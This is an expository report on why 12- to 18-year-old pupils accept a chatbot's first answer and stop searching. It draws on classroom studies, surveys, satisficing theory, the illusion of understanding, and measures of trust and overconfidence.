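# Adolescent learners who accept a chatbot's first answer: trust, overconfidence and shortened inquiry

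## Accepting a first answer and ending a search

Some school pupils accept an AI chatbot's first answer and look no further, even when it is vague, incomplete or wrong. Researchers in education and psychology have started to study this behaviour in learners aged about 12 to 18, mostly through surveys and in a few cases by watching pupils at work. A science problem from one of the classroom studies shows how pupils can stop searching too soon without doing anything obviously foolish.

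In *Investigating Middle School Students' Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six problems to solve with ChatGPT. In one problem, a girl has found a book that explains how scientists use rock layers to date fossils. The pupil has to work out which fossils in a picture of rock layers are the oldest. The suggested prompt for ChatGPT is "What are the oldest fossils?"

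That question leaves out the picture. It is a sensible question about the world, and a chatbot can answer it correctly, for instance by saying that microbes left traces in Australian rock about three and a half billion years ago, but that answer doesn't help Yara. The researchers give two examples of answers they counted as inadequate. One put the oldest fossils several metres down, or tens of metres, depending on their age and the history of the region. The other put them at a depth of 50 kilometres, which is wrong. To count as adequate, an answer had to include the information needed to solve the task, which is that the oldest fossils lie in the deepest layer. A pupil who knows this can point to the right layer in the picture.

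### The question-answer cycle

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text which words are likely to follow others. The model builds its answer piece by piece as a likely continuation of the prompt, the text a user types. Further training has made these continuations resemble helpful replies. When a prompt leaves out a detail, the answer tends to fit the most common reading of what the user typed.

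Abdelghani and colleagues handed out their problems on paper and put part of the necessary information into the pictures, so that a pupil had to notice what was missing from a prompt and supply it in words. Half of the suggested prompts were well-specified, with the details the task needs, and half were underspecified (the researchers call them "efficient" and "inefficient"). For the fossils, the well-specified version was "At what depth in a rock's layers can we find the oldest fossils?" Surprisingly, this prompt asks for the general rule needed to interpret the picture instead of describing the picture itself. To come up with it, a pupil must first think about what sort of answer would help. The inadequate answers about metres and kilometres seem to be replies to this better question, so people evidently still have to read the answer carefully even when the prompt is good.

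That work is part of what this report calls the question-answer cycle. The cycle begins when a learner notices a gap in their own knowledge. For example, a pupil looks at Yara's picture and realises that they do not know how the position of a layer relates to its age. (A pupil who thinks that the biggest fossil must be the oldest notices no gap and has nothing to ask.) Next, the learner turns the gap into a question, which means deciding what to tell the chatbot. Then they judge whether the answer lets them do the task, which here is to pick out a fossil in the picture. After that, they can ask a follow-up question, which is a further question to the chatbot on the same task, such as whether lower layers are older than upper ones. They can instead stop, or turn to verification, which means checking the answer against another source, such as a teacher or the textbook page on rock layers.

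In a classroom, the teacher does part of this work. A teacher who hears "What are the oldest fossils?" will probably ask "Do you mean in the picture?", which gives the pupil a better question. Abdelghani and colleagues describe chatbots as typically giving a complete and assured answer even to a vague question, which leaves the pupil to go through the whole cycle alone. The pupils in the French study were told they could ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked, but they seldom asked another when an answer fell short.

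### Stopping early and stopping too early

Early acceptance means taking the chatbot's first answer as good enough, without asking a follow-up question or checking elsewhere. Premature termination means ending a search when the answer is still inadequate and more searching would probably have improved it.

Early acceptance and premature termination often occur together, but they are different, and the difference matters for almost every study on the subject. Suppose ChatGPT's first reply to a pupil is that the oldest fossils lie in the deepest layer. The pupil reads it, looks at the picture, writes down the fossils at the bottom and moves on to the next problem. This is early acceptance, and there is nothing wrong with it when the first answer is good. A pupil who double-checked every correct answer would get through fewer problems and learn little more from each. Now suppose the first reply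 is the one about tens of metres, and the pupil copies it down and moves on. This is both early acceptance and premature termination, because one more question would very likely have produced the rule about layers.

Premature termination can also happen late in a search. A pupil might ask three follow-up questions, collect three paragraphs about the geology of fossils and give up with the task unsolved, although the textbook on the desk has the answer. However, stopping without an adequate answer is not always premature. If the chatbot keeps returning the same generality and there is no book or teacher within reach, further search would probably not help, and stopping is reasonable.

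A count of pupils who asked only one question cannot by itself show how many stopped too soon. Someone also has to grade the answers they stopped at. Even then, the pupil's own work may be better or worse than the chatbot's, because a pupil can spot the flaw in a poor answer and still solve the problem, or receive a good answer and fail to understand it. Abdelghani and colleagues graded the pupils' written solutions separately from ChatGPT's answers for this reason.

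### Trust, reliance and overconfidence

Teenagers may accept a chatbot's first answer because they trust chatbots too much, but this explanation does not distinguish between an attitude, a behaviour and an error of judgement.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the chatbot's answers are reliable. The young person quoted in the title of Leibniz-HBI's *He Just Does Everything Right. He’s Simply Smart* was expressing trust, but did not say what they do with the chatbot's answers.

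Reliance means using an answer, whatever one's attitude to it. A pupil with five minutes before the bell who copies an answer they half suspect is wrong relies on the chatbot without much trusting it. Over-reliance is adopting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Surveys can measure attitude and behaviour separately if they include questions about each. Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026), in *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, did so with pupils aged 12 to 15 at three schools, and found both low trust and little checking.

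Overconfidence is confidence above what accuracy warrants. A pupil who judges ten chatbot answers, feels certain about all ten and is right about six is overconfident in their skill with the chatbot. Pupils can also be overconfident in the chatbot itself or in their own understanding of the subject. Believing that a chatbot knows everything is overconfidence in the chatbot, and researchers in Tübingen and Kiel warn that young people correct this belief only in exceptional cases, according to Universität Tübingen's *Fehlvorstellungen über KI drohen Bildungsunterschiede zu verschärfen* (2026). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that about a quarter of American teenagers feel extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. Some of them may well be as good as they think, so one would need to test their ability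 before calling them overconfident.

### One composed answer or a page of links

If Yara had typed the question into a traditional search engine, the result would have been a page of links, perhaps to a museum, an encyclopaedia and a news story about a recent find. Each source has its own author and address, and the pupil has to choose one, open it and look for the relevant passage. This is slower, but it shows the pupil several sources before they have read any of them. The pupil may then notice that the sources disagree, and that none of them is about the picture in the exercise.

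A chatbot chooses and combines information before the pupil starts to read, then presents it as one continuous text. The tone is much the same whether or not the content is reliable, and nothing on the screen shows where a second source might have differed.

This contrast is less sharp with current chatbots. Many can search the web before they answer and link to their sources, which makes verification easier, but only if the pupil opens the links. Many also accept images, so a pupil who photographs Yara's picture can supply what the typed question leaves out. Some products, such as Perplexity and NotebookLM, are built around sources. Perplexity writes answers from web pages and cites them, while NotebookLM works from documents the user provides. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey by an American advocacy group for children's online safety, found that 31% of the teenagers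 who use AI for schoolwork use such research tools.

Google and other search engines now place an AI-written summary above the links, so a pupil who searches the web may also see a single composed answer first. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers what they usually do first when they are stuck on schoolwork, 12% chose an internet search with an AI summary available, 10% a search without one, and 10% an AI app or tool. bildungsklick's *JIM-Studie 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026) reports, from an annual survey of 12- to 19-year-olds in Germany, that one in four reads only the AI answer when using a search engine. A study that compares "chatbot" with "web search" therefore needs a date and a description of the search page.

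### How many teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork

The newest national figure for the United States is that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork. It comes from a Common Sense Media survey, for which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2026. The survey asked about "AI tools", which included chatbots, image generators and writing assistants such as Grammarly. Of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which is just under half of all American teenagers.

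In a Pew survey from half a year earlier, McClain and colleagues asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages about chatbots in September and October 2025, and 54% said they had used one for help with schoolwork. That is 16 points below that 70%, perhaps partly because Pew asked only about chatbots. Most of these users got help with only part of their work. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% some of it and 23% a little. Use has grown fast, though the exact increase is uncertain. *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) gives Pew's 2024 figure as 26%, but that earlier question covered only ChatGPT.

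Figures for any chatbot use are higher. The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot at least once, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

Common Sense Media also asked what pupils do with the tools, and allowed several replies. Among those who use AI for schoolwork, 25% sometimes get an answer and use it as it is, 31% get an answer and rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 35% get an answer and fix or improve it using what they know. In total, 63% chose at least one of these. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes this whole group as using AI in ways that "offload critical thinking". That seems too sweeping for the pupils who correct an answer from their own knowledge,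 because they have to judge it first. The 25% who use an answer as it is come closest to early acceptance, and they amount to about 17% of all American teenagers. Even they may have asked follow-up questions before copying, and the survey did not record whether the answers were any good. More users (77%) use AI without getting a direct answer, for instance to find ideas for an assignment or to check finished work.

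Surveys elsewhere in Europe and in Britain found similar levels of use, though their questions vary considerably. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, conducted a representative telephone survey of 502 people aged 14 to 19. Two thirds of pupils had used AI for school, and 23% admitted that they mostly let it do their homework (*Studienbericht Digitale Schule 2025*, 2025). Kaiser-Müller's *Neue Studie* (2026), an article in an Austrian journal, reports a figure of 73% for use in school matters and homework.

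The evidence from Britain is more mixed. The National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers use of generative AI to support literacy*, based on a survey of more than 60,000 people aged 13 to 18 in early 2025, found that the share who use generative AI at all had fallen in a year from 77.1% to 66.5%, while the share who use it at least weekly had risen from 31.1% to 45.6%. Apparently some of those who were only trying it out had stopped, while others had become regular users. Oxford University Press's *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* describes classroom exercises in which 72% of the pupils who could have used an AI tool for a short piece of writing chose not to.

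Researchers study 13- to 17-year-olds separately for two reasons. Their metacognition, the ability to monitor what they know and steer their learning accordingly, is still developing. Abdelghani and colleagues also point out that pupils of these ages increasingly use chatbots but report a limited understanding of how the tools work. Most of the evidence comes from university students and other adults, and Yap and colleagues caution that it cannot replace data on adolescents.

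## Theories of why a first answer ends a search

Most of the theories that might explain why learners accept a first answer are older than chatbots. Some describe stopping as a sensible response to limited time, while others hold that learners stop because they overestimate how much they have understood. These theories make different predictions about who will stop too soon, and when.

### Taking the first answer that will do

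Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person compares all the available options and picks the best. Herbert Simon doubted that anyone could do the necessary calculations. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, without knowing whether a later buyer would have paid $25,000.

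Simon soon named this behaviour satisficing and used "aspiration level" for the standard an option has to meet. A pupil with Yara's fossil problem stops searching at the first answer that looks good enough to write down, even if one more question would have produced a better one. Pupils should therefore stop sooner when the standard is low, for instance when a teacher only checks that the homework is done, and later when they expect to defend their answer in front of the class.

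Satisficing works well only if people can tell whether an option is good enough. A house seller can tell from the price offered. In Simon's other example, a chess player looks for a good move instead of the best one. Simon pointed out that the player must be reasonably good at noticing when a winning position has turned into a draw or a loss. A pupil who knows little about rock layers may not be able to judge an answer about them. Satisficing can explain why a pupil stops at an answer that looks adequate, but not why an inadequate answer looks adequate.

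Simon also suggested that, over a series of searches, people who easily find satisfactory options raise their aspiration level. On this view, pupils who use chatbots a lot should become harder to please. But he allowed that such people might also consider a narrower range of options. A pupil who always gets something usable from ChatGPT might stop thinking of the textbook. Simon expected the balance between these adjustments to vary between people, so his theory doesn't settle whether experience with chatbots makes pupils more or less careful.

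Later researchers tried to describe more precisely how people decide they have enough information. Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe (2007) had 115 people search the web for a television, a map and a job to find out which of five stopping rules they used. A person might stop after completing a mental list of requirements, after settling a single criterion, after collecting what feels like enough material, when new information adds little, or when their overall picture no longer changes. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, repeated the study with newer search technology. People used rules similar to those in the earlier study for well-structured tasks but different ones for poorly structured tasks, which suggests that the search tool can affect how people decide to stop.

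Buying televisions and looking for jobs differ greatly from science homework, so applying the five rules to chatbots is guesswork. Still, three of the rules can end a search after one answer. A chatbot's four tidy paragraphs may immediately feel like enough material, and they may well cover everything on a short mental list. The other two rules require comparing earlier and later information, so a pupil who follows them has to ask or look up at least one more thing. If the rules do apply to chatbots, which one a pupil uses matters, perhaps as much as how high a standard they set.

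### When another question is worth asking

In an appendix, Simon showed that a fully informed house seller should accept no less today than the price they can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from then on. A pupil faces a similar choice between the answer on the screen and what another question might bring.

A simple stopping rule makes this concrete. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities in pupils. Let q be the chance that the answer is inadequate, r the chance that more searching repairs an inadequate answer, V the value of a good answer and c the cost of searching. Searching further helps only if the answer is inadequate and the search repairs it, so its expected benefit is q × r × V. The pupil should continue if

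q × r × V > c.

Suppose a good answer is worth ten minutes of the pupil's time (V = 10), and another question takes one minute (c = 1) and has a 60% chance of repairing an inadequate answer (r = 0.6). If the chance that the answer is inadequate is 50% (q = 0.5), another question has an expected benefit of 3 minutes and takes 1, so the pupil should go on. If that chance is only 10% (q = 0.1), the expected benefit is 0.6 minutes, so the pupil should stop. The expected benefit equals the time spent when q = 1/6, or about 17%.

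In this rule, overconfidence is an estimate of q that is too low. A pupil who puts q at 0.1 when it is really 0.5 stops, and loses 2 minutes' worth on average. Underestimating q does harm only if the estimate falls below the break-even point. If q is still 0.5, a pupil who puts it at 0.3 is also overconfident but asks again.

Pupils can also stop too soon without being overconfident. Abdelghani and colleagues report that their 14- and 15-year-olds usually moved on even after rating ChatGPT's answer as unsatisfactory. These pupils' estimate of q must therefore have been high. With q close to 1, the rule gives a benefit of almost 6 against a c of 1, which favours asking again. Either the pupils didn't expect a better answer from a second try (a low r), didn't much care about getting the problem right (a low V), or found it tedious to type another question (a high c). The researchers list typing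 proficiency among the things they had no time to measure.

Simon would have objected to using the rule to describe how pupils think, because his central argument was that people generally don't know how much time and effort searching takes. The rule is better used to judge afterwards whether a pupil stopped too early.

### Mistaking a smooth explanation for understanding

One reason a pupil might underestimate q is the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil discovered it in 2002 by asking people about everyday objects.

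*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also re-rated their understanding, and the ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Most seem to have overestimated how well they could explain something like a zipper before they tried.

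People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, for knowing how its parts produce the result. Much of school science is about mechanisms. If the illusion carries over to chatbots, pupils will probably stop too soon more often when they ask why the deepest layers hold the oldest fossils than when they ask for a date.

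Rozenblit and Keil asked people about what they already knew, whereas a pupil using a chatbot has just read an explanation, which may make overconfidence worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. This would explain why a pupil can follow every sentence of a fluent paragraph about sedimentation and feel finished, but be unable to say which fossil in the picture is the oldest. A pupil who tries to explain the picture before deciding to stop is more likely to notice this gap in their understanding.

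Abdelghani and colleagues called a later version of their paper *The Illusion of Understanding*. Their pupils had to write up each solution in their own words, in at most three sentences, but only after they felt satisfied and had ended the search. The researchers didn't ask them to rate their understanding again, so the study can't show the drop in confidence that Rozenblit and Keil found. It shows that pupils misjudged answers, which fits the illusion but could have other causes, such as not knowing enough geology.

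Internet search seems to inflate people's sense of their own knowledge. In experiments with adults published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves as better able to explain other, unrelated things. They apparently mistook having access to information for knowing it. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the idea to AI and adds that people may mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. This is plausible, but the original experiments tested ordinary web search, so on their own they give no reason to expect pupils to stop earlier with a chatbot than with a page of links.

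### When an answer ends curiosity

Celeste Kidd, a psychologist and one of Abdelghani's co-authors, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane proposed a different mechanism in a 2023 article in *Science*. People ask a question when they are uncertain, which is also when they are most open to learning. An answer can reduce their uncertainty, and with it their curiosity, even if it is wrong. After that, they don't weigh further evidence as they did while they were still making up their minds.

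Kidd and Birhane argued that chatbots make this worse because people form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. People show doubt when they hesitate, correct themselves or say "I think", whereas a language model produces fluent text with none of these signals. Kidd and Birhane expected children to be especially vulnerable because they know less and more readily treat technology as if it were a person.

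Part of this is out of date, because chatbot answers now sometimes include a warning that they are uncertain, although a pupil may skip over it. The article also bases its argument on earlier psychological experiments and reports no new data on chatbot use by teenagers or anyone else.

Even so, Kidd and Birhane's account leads to a different prediction from satisficing. A pupil who merely satisfices should be happy to swap a poor answer for a better one that turns up without any effort, for instance when a teacher mentions the rule about layers the next morning. If Kidd and Birhane are right, the pupil will resist the correction because the question no longer feels open. A warning before the first answer should then help more than a correction afterwards.

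### What younger children do with weak answers

Weak answers can instead make people more curious, provided they notice the weakness. Most of the evidence for this comes from children younger than 12.

In *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017) asked children aged 6, 8 and 10 to judge answers to questions about unfamiliar animals. Some answers were circular, meaning that they only repeated the question. For example, the circular answer to why pangolins climb trees was that there are trees around for them to climb, while a good answer was that they eat insects that live in trees. Afterwards, the children could take home as many fact cards about the animals as they liked. Among the 8- and 10-year-olds in the first study, those who rated the circular answers lower tended to take more cards (a correlation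 of −0.43). A second study with 87 children found a weaker link in the same direction (−0.24).

Mills, Sands and colleagues (2019), in *I Want to Know More!*, studied a situation closer to that of a pupil with a chatbot. They gave 81 children aged 7 to 10 a tablet app with questions and answers about 12 animals. After rating an answer, a child could ask for more information or go back to the menu and pick another animal. Children asked for more information more often after circular answers than after answers that explained a mechanism, and more often after answers they had rated low.

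Abdelghani and colleagues write that children can pick out useful questions by age seven and recognise weak explanations by ten, which makes it surprising that the 14- and 15-year-olds in their own study had such trouble with ChatGPT. The studies behind these claims are less clear-cut than the two ages suggest.

*Determining Who to Question, What to Ask, and How Much Information to Ask for* (Mills, Legare and Grant, 2011) is cited for the age of seven, but its participants were only 3 to 5 years old. The children solved problems by questioning two informants. One knew the answers, and the other was always wrong or always admitted ignorance. The best predictor of success was whether a child had gathered enough information before answering. So even preschool children can do some of this information gathering when the task is simple enough.

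Children take longer to learn to make up good questions. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* reviews studies of the game of twenty questions, in which a question like "Is it a fruit?" usually rules out more options than "Is it the apple?". In one study, 83% of the questions from second graders (about seven or eight years old) were still guesses at a single object. In other studies, 80% of questions narrowed down the options by fifth grade, when children are about ten or eleven.

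The claim about ten-year-olds also needs qualifying. They were the only age group to rate circular answers below the midpoint of the scale in the first of the 2017 studies, and no age group did so in the second. Older children reliably rated circular answers lower than good ones, but most children still considered them passable. Children rated bizarre or irrelevant answers much more harshly. They seem to readily notice when an answer misses the subject, but are more lenient with one that stays on the subject and says nothing useful. The reply that Yara's oldest fossils were several metres or tens of metres down was of the second kind.

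### Why these skills might not appear with a chatbot

The children in the 2017 studies had several advantages over a pupil with a chatbot. The experimenter told them beforehand that some of the people answering knew a lot and others very little, so the children expected the answers to vary in quality. The answers were one sentence long. The children could spot a circular answer by comparing it with the question, even if they knew nothing about pangolins, whereas a pupil has to work out what the fossil task requires to see that "tens of metres" is useless. To get more information, the children only had to take a card or use the app, while the French pupils had to think of a new question.

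Abdelghani and colleagues required the pupils to rate every answer from ChatGPT, just as the younger children rated theirs, so the pupils' poor judgement can't be blamed on their not being asked to judge.

How people see the source may also matter. Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues (2018), in *Question-asking in childhood*, describe children as deciding whether to ask by weighing the benefits against drawbacks such as the embarrassment of showing ignorance in front of others. They suggest that children may put less effort into wording a question when the person they are asking is friendly and available, because they can always ask another. The same should apply to a chatbot, which a pupil can question without embarrassment. But putting little effort into the first question is reasonable only if the pupil goes on to ask a second one.

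Ronfard and colleagues also suggest that putting effort into a question can help the asker judge the answer. Someone who has thought about what a good answer must contain can spot what is missing. A pupil who copies a prompt from a worksheet skips this step and may have little to judge the answer by. That could explain why bad questions and uncritical reading occur together. However, Ronfard and colleagues were reviewing research on infants and primary school children, and they offered both points as possibilities.

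Two experiments with 310 children aged 4 to 6 suggest that young children judge voice assistants' explanations less strictly than teachers' (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants, Teachers, and Peers?*). An experimenter read out two answers to a science question, one supposedly from a voice assistant such as Alexa and the other from another child or, in the second experiment, a teacher. When the teacher's answers were circular, children were as likely to call them "not very good" as "good". When the voice assistant's were circular, most children still called them good. However, children in the second experiment favoured the assistant somewhat more when its answers were better.

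Haber and colleagues think children may treat voice assistants as tools, valuing their speed and convenience instead of examining their answers. If teenagers do the same with chatbots, they might read a poor answer from ChatGPT less critically than the same answer from a teacher. But a five-year-old listening to an answer attributed to Alexa is in a very different situation from a fifteen-year-old typing to ChatGPT. In the second experiment, the six-year-olds already leaned more towards the teacher than the four-year-olds did.

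### When stopping early is sensible

There is a good case that most early stopping is not a problem. People don't check every dictionary entry or calculator result, and a pupil with homework in five subjects has better uses for the time. With the numbers above, a one-minute check is a waste of time whenever the chance of an inadequate answer is below 17%. Checking can also lead a pupil to abandon a correct answer after finding a worse source or misreading a good one.

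The case for stopping at the first answer gets stronger as models improve. When one answer in ten is inadequate, a one-minute check makes sense only if a good answer is worth more than about 17 minutes. When one in fifty is inadequate, a good answer has to be worth more than 83 minutes, and few homework answers are. The French pupils used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than the chatbots pupils have now. Teenagers who stop at the first answer today may be making a better bet than those pupils did, even if they are no more careful.

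This argument is right about many everyday questions, but whether an answer is adequate depends on the prompt as well as the model. In the French study, the same model gave good answers to most of the well-specified prompts but only a minority of the underspecified ones. A better model may still give an inadequate answer when the prompt leaves out what the task needs. A good answer can also matter more than it seems. If Kidd and Birhane are right that wrong answers are hard to dislodge, a student may repeat a homework mistake in the exam.

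The chance of a bad answer can also differ widely from one answer to another. Suppose a pupil gets 100 answers, of which 90 have a 4% chance of being inadequate and 10 have a 64% chance, for an average of 10%. With the same values as before, checking all of them takes 100 minutes and brings a benefit worth 60 minutes. Checking only the ten doubtful ones takes 10 minutes and brings a benefit worth about 38. A pupil who distrusts every answer enough to check it would therefore be worse off than one who accepts them all, and checking helps only if the pupil can tell which ten to doubt.

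## How trust, overconfidence and early stopping are measured

To test directly whether pupils know which chatbot answers to doubt, researchers need answers of known quality and a record of what each pupil did with them. Many studies of teenagers use a questionnaire instead, because it is much less work and can be given to a whole year group at once. However, the scores are often hard to interpret.

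### A questionnaire about ChatGPT

Abdelghani and colleagues asked pupils aged 14 and 15 to rate their agreement with 24 statements about ChatGPT on a four-point scale. They adapted the statements from a questionnaire that Bernabei et al. (2023) gave to 31 engineering students before and after the students wrote an essay with ChatGPT's help. Bernabei et al. drew on theories of technology acceptance, which try to predict whether people will take up a new tool. Asking whether ChatGPT seems useful, easy to use and trustworthy suits that purpose, but the answers can't show whether it deserves the trust.

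The adapted version has six subscales:

| Subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude and knowledge | 6 | "I know ChatGPT's limitations." |
| Trust | 4 | "ChatGPT's answers are accurate." |
| Social influence | 2 | "I plan to use ChatGPT to stay informed." |
| Fairness and ethics | 4 | "I don't see a problem with using ChatGPT to do schoolwork." |
| Usefulness | 5 | "Using the results provided by ChatGPT can help me get better grades at school." |
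| Effort and ease of use | 3 | "ChatGPT answers are directly usable without the need for changes." |

The statement about directly usable answers probably comes closest to measuring early acceptance. A pupil who copies answers as they are should agree with it, but their agreement counts towards the score for ease of use, not trust. One of the four trust statements is that ChatGPT's answers are understandable, and a pupil can agree with that while expecting half of the answers to be wrong.

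The fairness subscale combines four largely unrelated opinions: that ChatGPT saves learning time and so improves exam results, that using it for schoolwork is fine, that people can use it to spread false information, and that keeping one's data confidential is important. The first would fit better under usefulness. A sensible pupil could strongly agree with all four. If the researchers reverse the scores for the last two, so that a high total means a favourable view, this pupil gets 6 points out of 12, the same as a pupil who strongly disagrees with all four.

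Abdelghani and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.8 for the questionnaire. Alpha measures how consistently people's replies to different statements go together, and researchers usually regard 0.8 as good. However, alpha also rises with the number of statements. For k statements with similar variances and an average correlation of r between them,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With 24 statements, an average correlation of only 0.14 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.8. The trust subscale has four statements, and with the same average correlation its alpha would be only 0.4. A high alpha for the whole questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the trust statements measure trust.

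Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, used the same questionnaire with 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9, mostly aged 13 to 15. They treat the results as secondary and note that nobody has formally validated the questionnaire for this age group, for instance by checking that the statements in each subscale belong together. The scoring also differs from that of Abdelghani and colleagues, who gave each statement 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 72. Clerc and colleagues give a maximum of 96, which implies 1 to 4 points per statement. Raw totals from the two studies are therefore not comparable, since a total of 48 is two thirds of the way up the first scale but only one third of the way up the second.

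### Scales for trust in any technology

Gulati, Sousa and Lamas (2019) present a more general measure in *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale*. Their Human-Computer Trust Scale has 12 statements, in which researchers can insert the name of almost any technology, and people reply on a five-point scale. *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), a study of interactive models for people who are blind or have low vision, uses a version with three statements each on risk ("It is risky to interact with the model"), benevolence (whether people expect the model to serve their interests), competence, and reciprocity (such as "I can trust the information presented to me by the model").

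This last statement is very close to trust in the sense of expecting reliable answers, while the others are broader. A pupil who thinks a chatbot company cares only about profit might score low on benevolence but still believe everything the chatbot writes about fossils. The subscales are therefore more useful than the total score for research on early acceptance.

Deciding how much trust is too much is also difficult. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposed cut-offs for a revised nine-statement version of the scale. Researchers reverse the scores for the two statements about risk, then average all nine. An average of up to 2.30 counts as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or more as overtrust.

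These ranges may not apply to pupils using chatbots, because they come from online surveys of 938 people who had watched a short video about police facial recognition or about paying by face. Besides responding to the nine statements, people chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Beltrão and colleagues decided in advance that complete trust was too much, and derived the cut-offs from the scores of people who chose the different descriptions. They didn't compare anyone's trust with how often the systems were right. They call the ranges a starting point for interpretation and warn against generalising from two similar technologies. The revised version also covers whether laws and regulations protect the user, so a teenager who never doubts a chatbot's answers would still get a lower trust score if they thought governments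 had failed to regulate AI.

Asking people to choose between seven descriptions measures trust with a single survey item. Large surveys often have room for only one question on trust, and a single item is easy to report, but it can't distinguish small differences in opinion. In the smaller of the two surveys, people who chose neighbouring descriptions often didn't differ reliably on the nine statements, so Beltrão and colleagues had to merge the seven descriptions into four groups.

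Answers to single survey items also depend heavily on the wording. The Pew question about how confident teenagers feel in using chatbots concerns their own skill, so a confident teenager may expect many mistakes and feel able to spot them. A general question about trust does not specify the task. A pupil who trusts a chatbot to summarise a novel but not to solve an equation must somehow combine the two judgements in one answer.

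### Asking pupils about their own thinking

Researchers also want to know whether pupils with better metacognition are less likely to stop too soon. Both French studies used the Junior Metacognitive Awareness Inventory, a questionnaire in which pupils rate 18 statements on a five-point scale. Half of the statements are about knowledge of one's own thinking, such as "I can judge when I understand something" and "I learn more when the subject interests me". The other half are about regulation, which means planning and checking one's work, such as thinking about what one needs to learn before starting and setting specific goals.

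Pupils who are worse at judging their own understanding may rate themselves higher on this questionnaire. A pupil who often thinks they understand something because the explanation was smooth won't notice the mistake, and will probably agree that they can judge when they understand. A more perceptive pupil may remember several times they were wrong and give a lower rating. The regulation statements are less vulnerable to this problem because they are about habits, but pupils may still describe the habits they think they should have.

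None of the questionnaire's statements mention chatbots. A pupil may carefully check that they have learned their vocabulary but never think to check ChatGPT's answers. Clerc and colleagues found no reliable link between pupils' self-reports and what they did, and they cite other research in which metacognition questionnaires correlated only weakly with people's judgements during a task.

### Overconfidence as a gap

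To show that people are overconfident, a study has to measure, on the same scale, how well they think they did and how well they actually did. The simplest measure of overconfidence is the estimated score minus the actual score.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, used this measure with 246 adults in the United States, whose average age was 40. They worked through 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, was shown next to the problems, and participants had to send it at least one prompt for each. Afterwards, they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly. On average they guessed 16.5 and scored 13.0, an overestimate of 3.5 problems.

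That gap shows overconfidence in what they could do with the chatbot. To measure overconfidence in the chatbot itself, Fernandes and colleagues also asked how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. The average guess was 17.7, but ChatGPT averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it on the problems 100 times without a human. The true gap is probably slightly smaller, because the guesses vary so much that a few people must have entered numbers above the maximum of 20. Still, people seem to have overrated the chatbot by about as much as they overrated their own work with it. Both errors may come from assuming that ChatGPT's answers were nearly always right.

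Overconfidence in one's own understanding is harder to measure, because researchers have to take the chatbot away. Participants in a study by Fernandes and colleagues thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI. The researchers didn't test them without it, but 3,543 people in an earlier study had averaged 9.5 on the same problems unaided. The comparison suggests some overconfidence, although the two groups may have differed in ability. A better method is to have learners predict their score on a test without the chatbot and then take the test. This matters particularly at school, where pupils usually sit exams unaided. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and didn't realise they had.

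Researchers need a comparison group without AI to tell whether AI caused a gap between people's estimated and actual scores. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues added such a group and promised extra money for accurate estimates. People using ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems (17.1 estimated, 13.3 actual), and those without AI by 3.9 (13.6 estimated, 9.7 actual). People are apparently overconfident about such problems even without AI.

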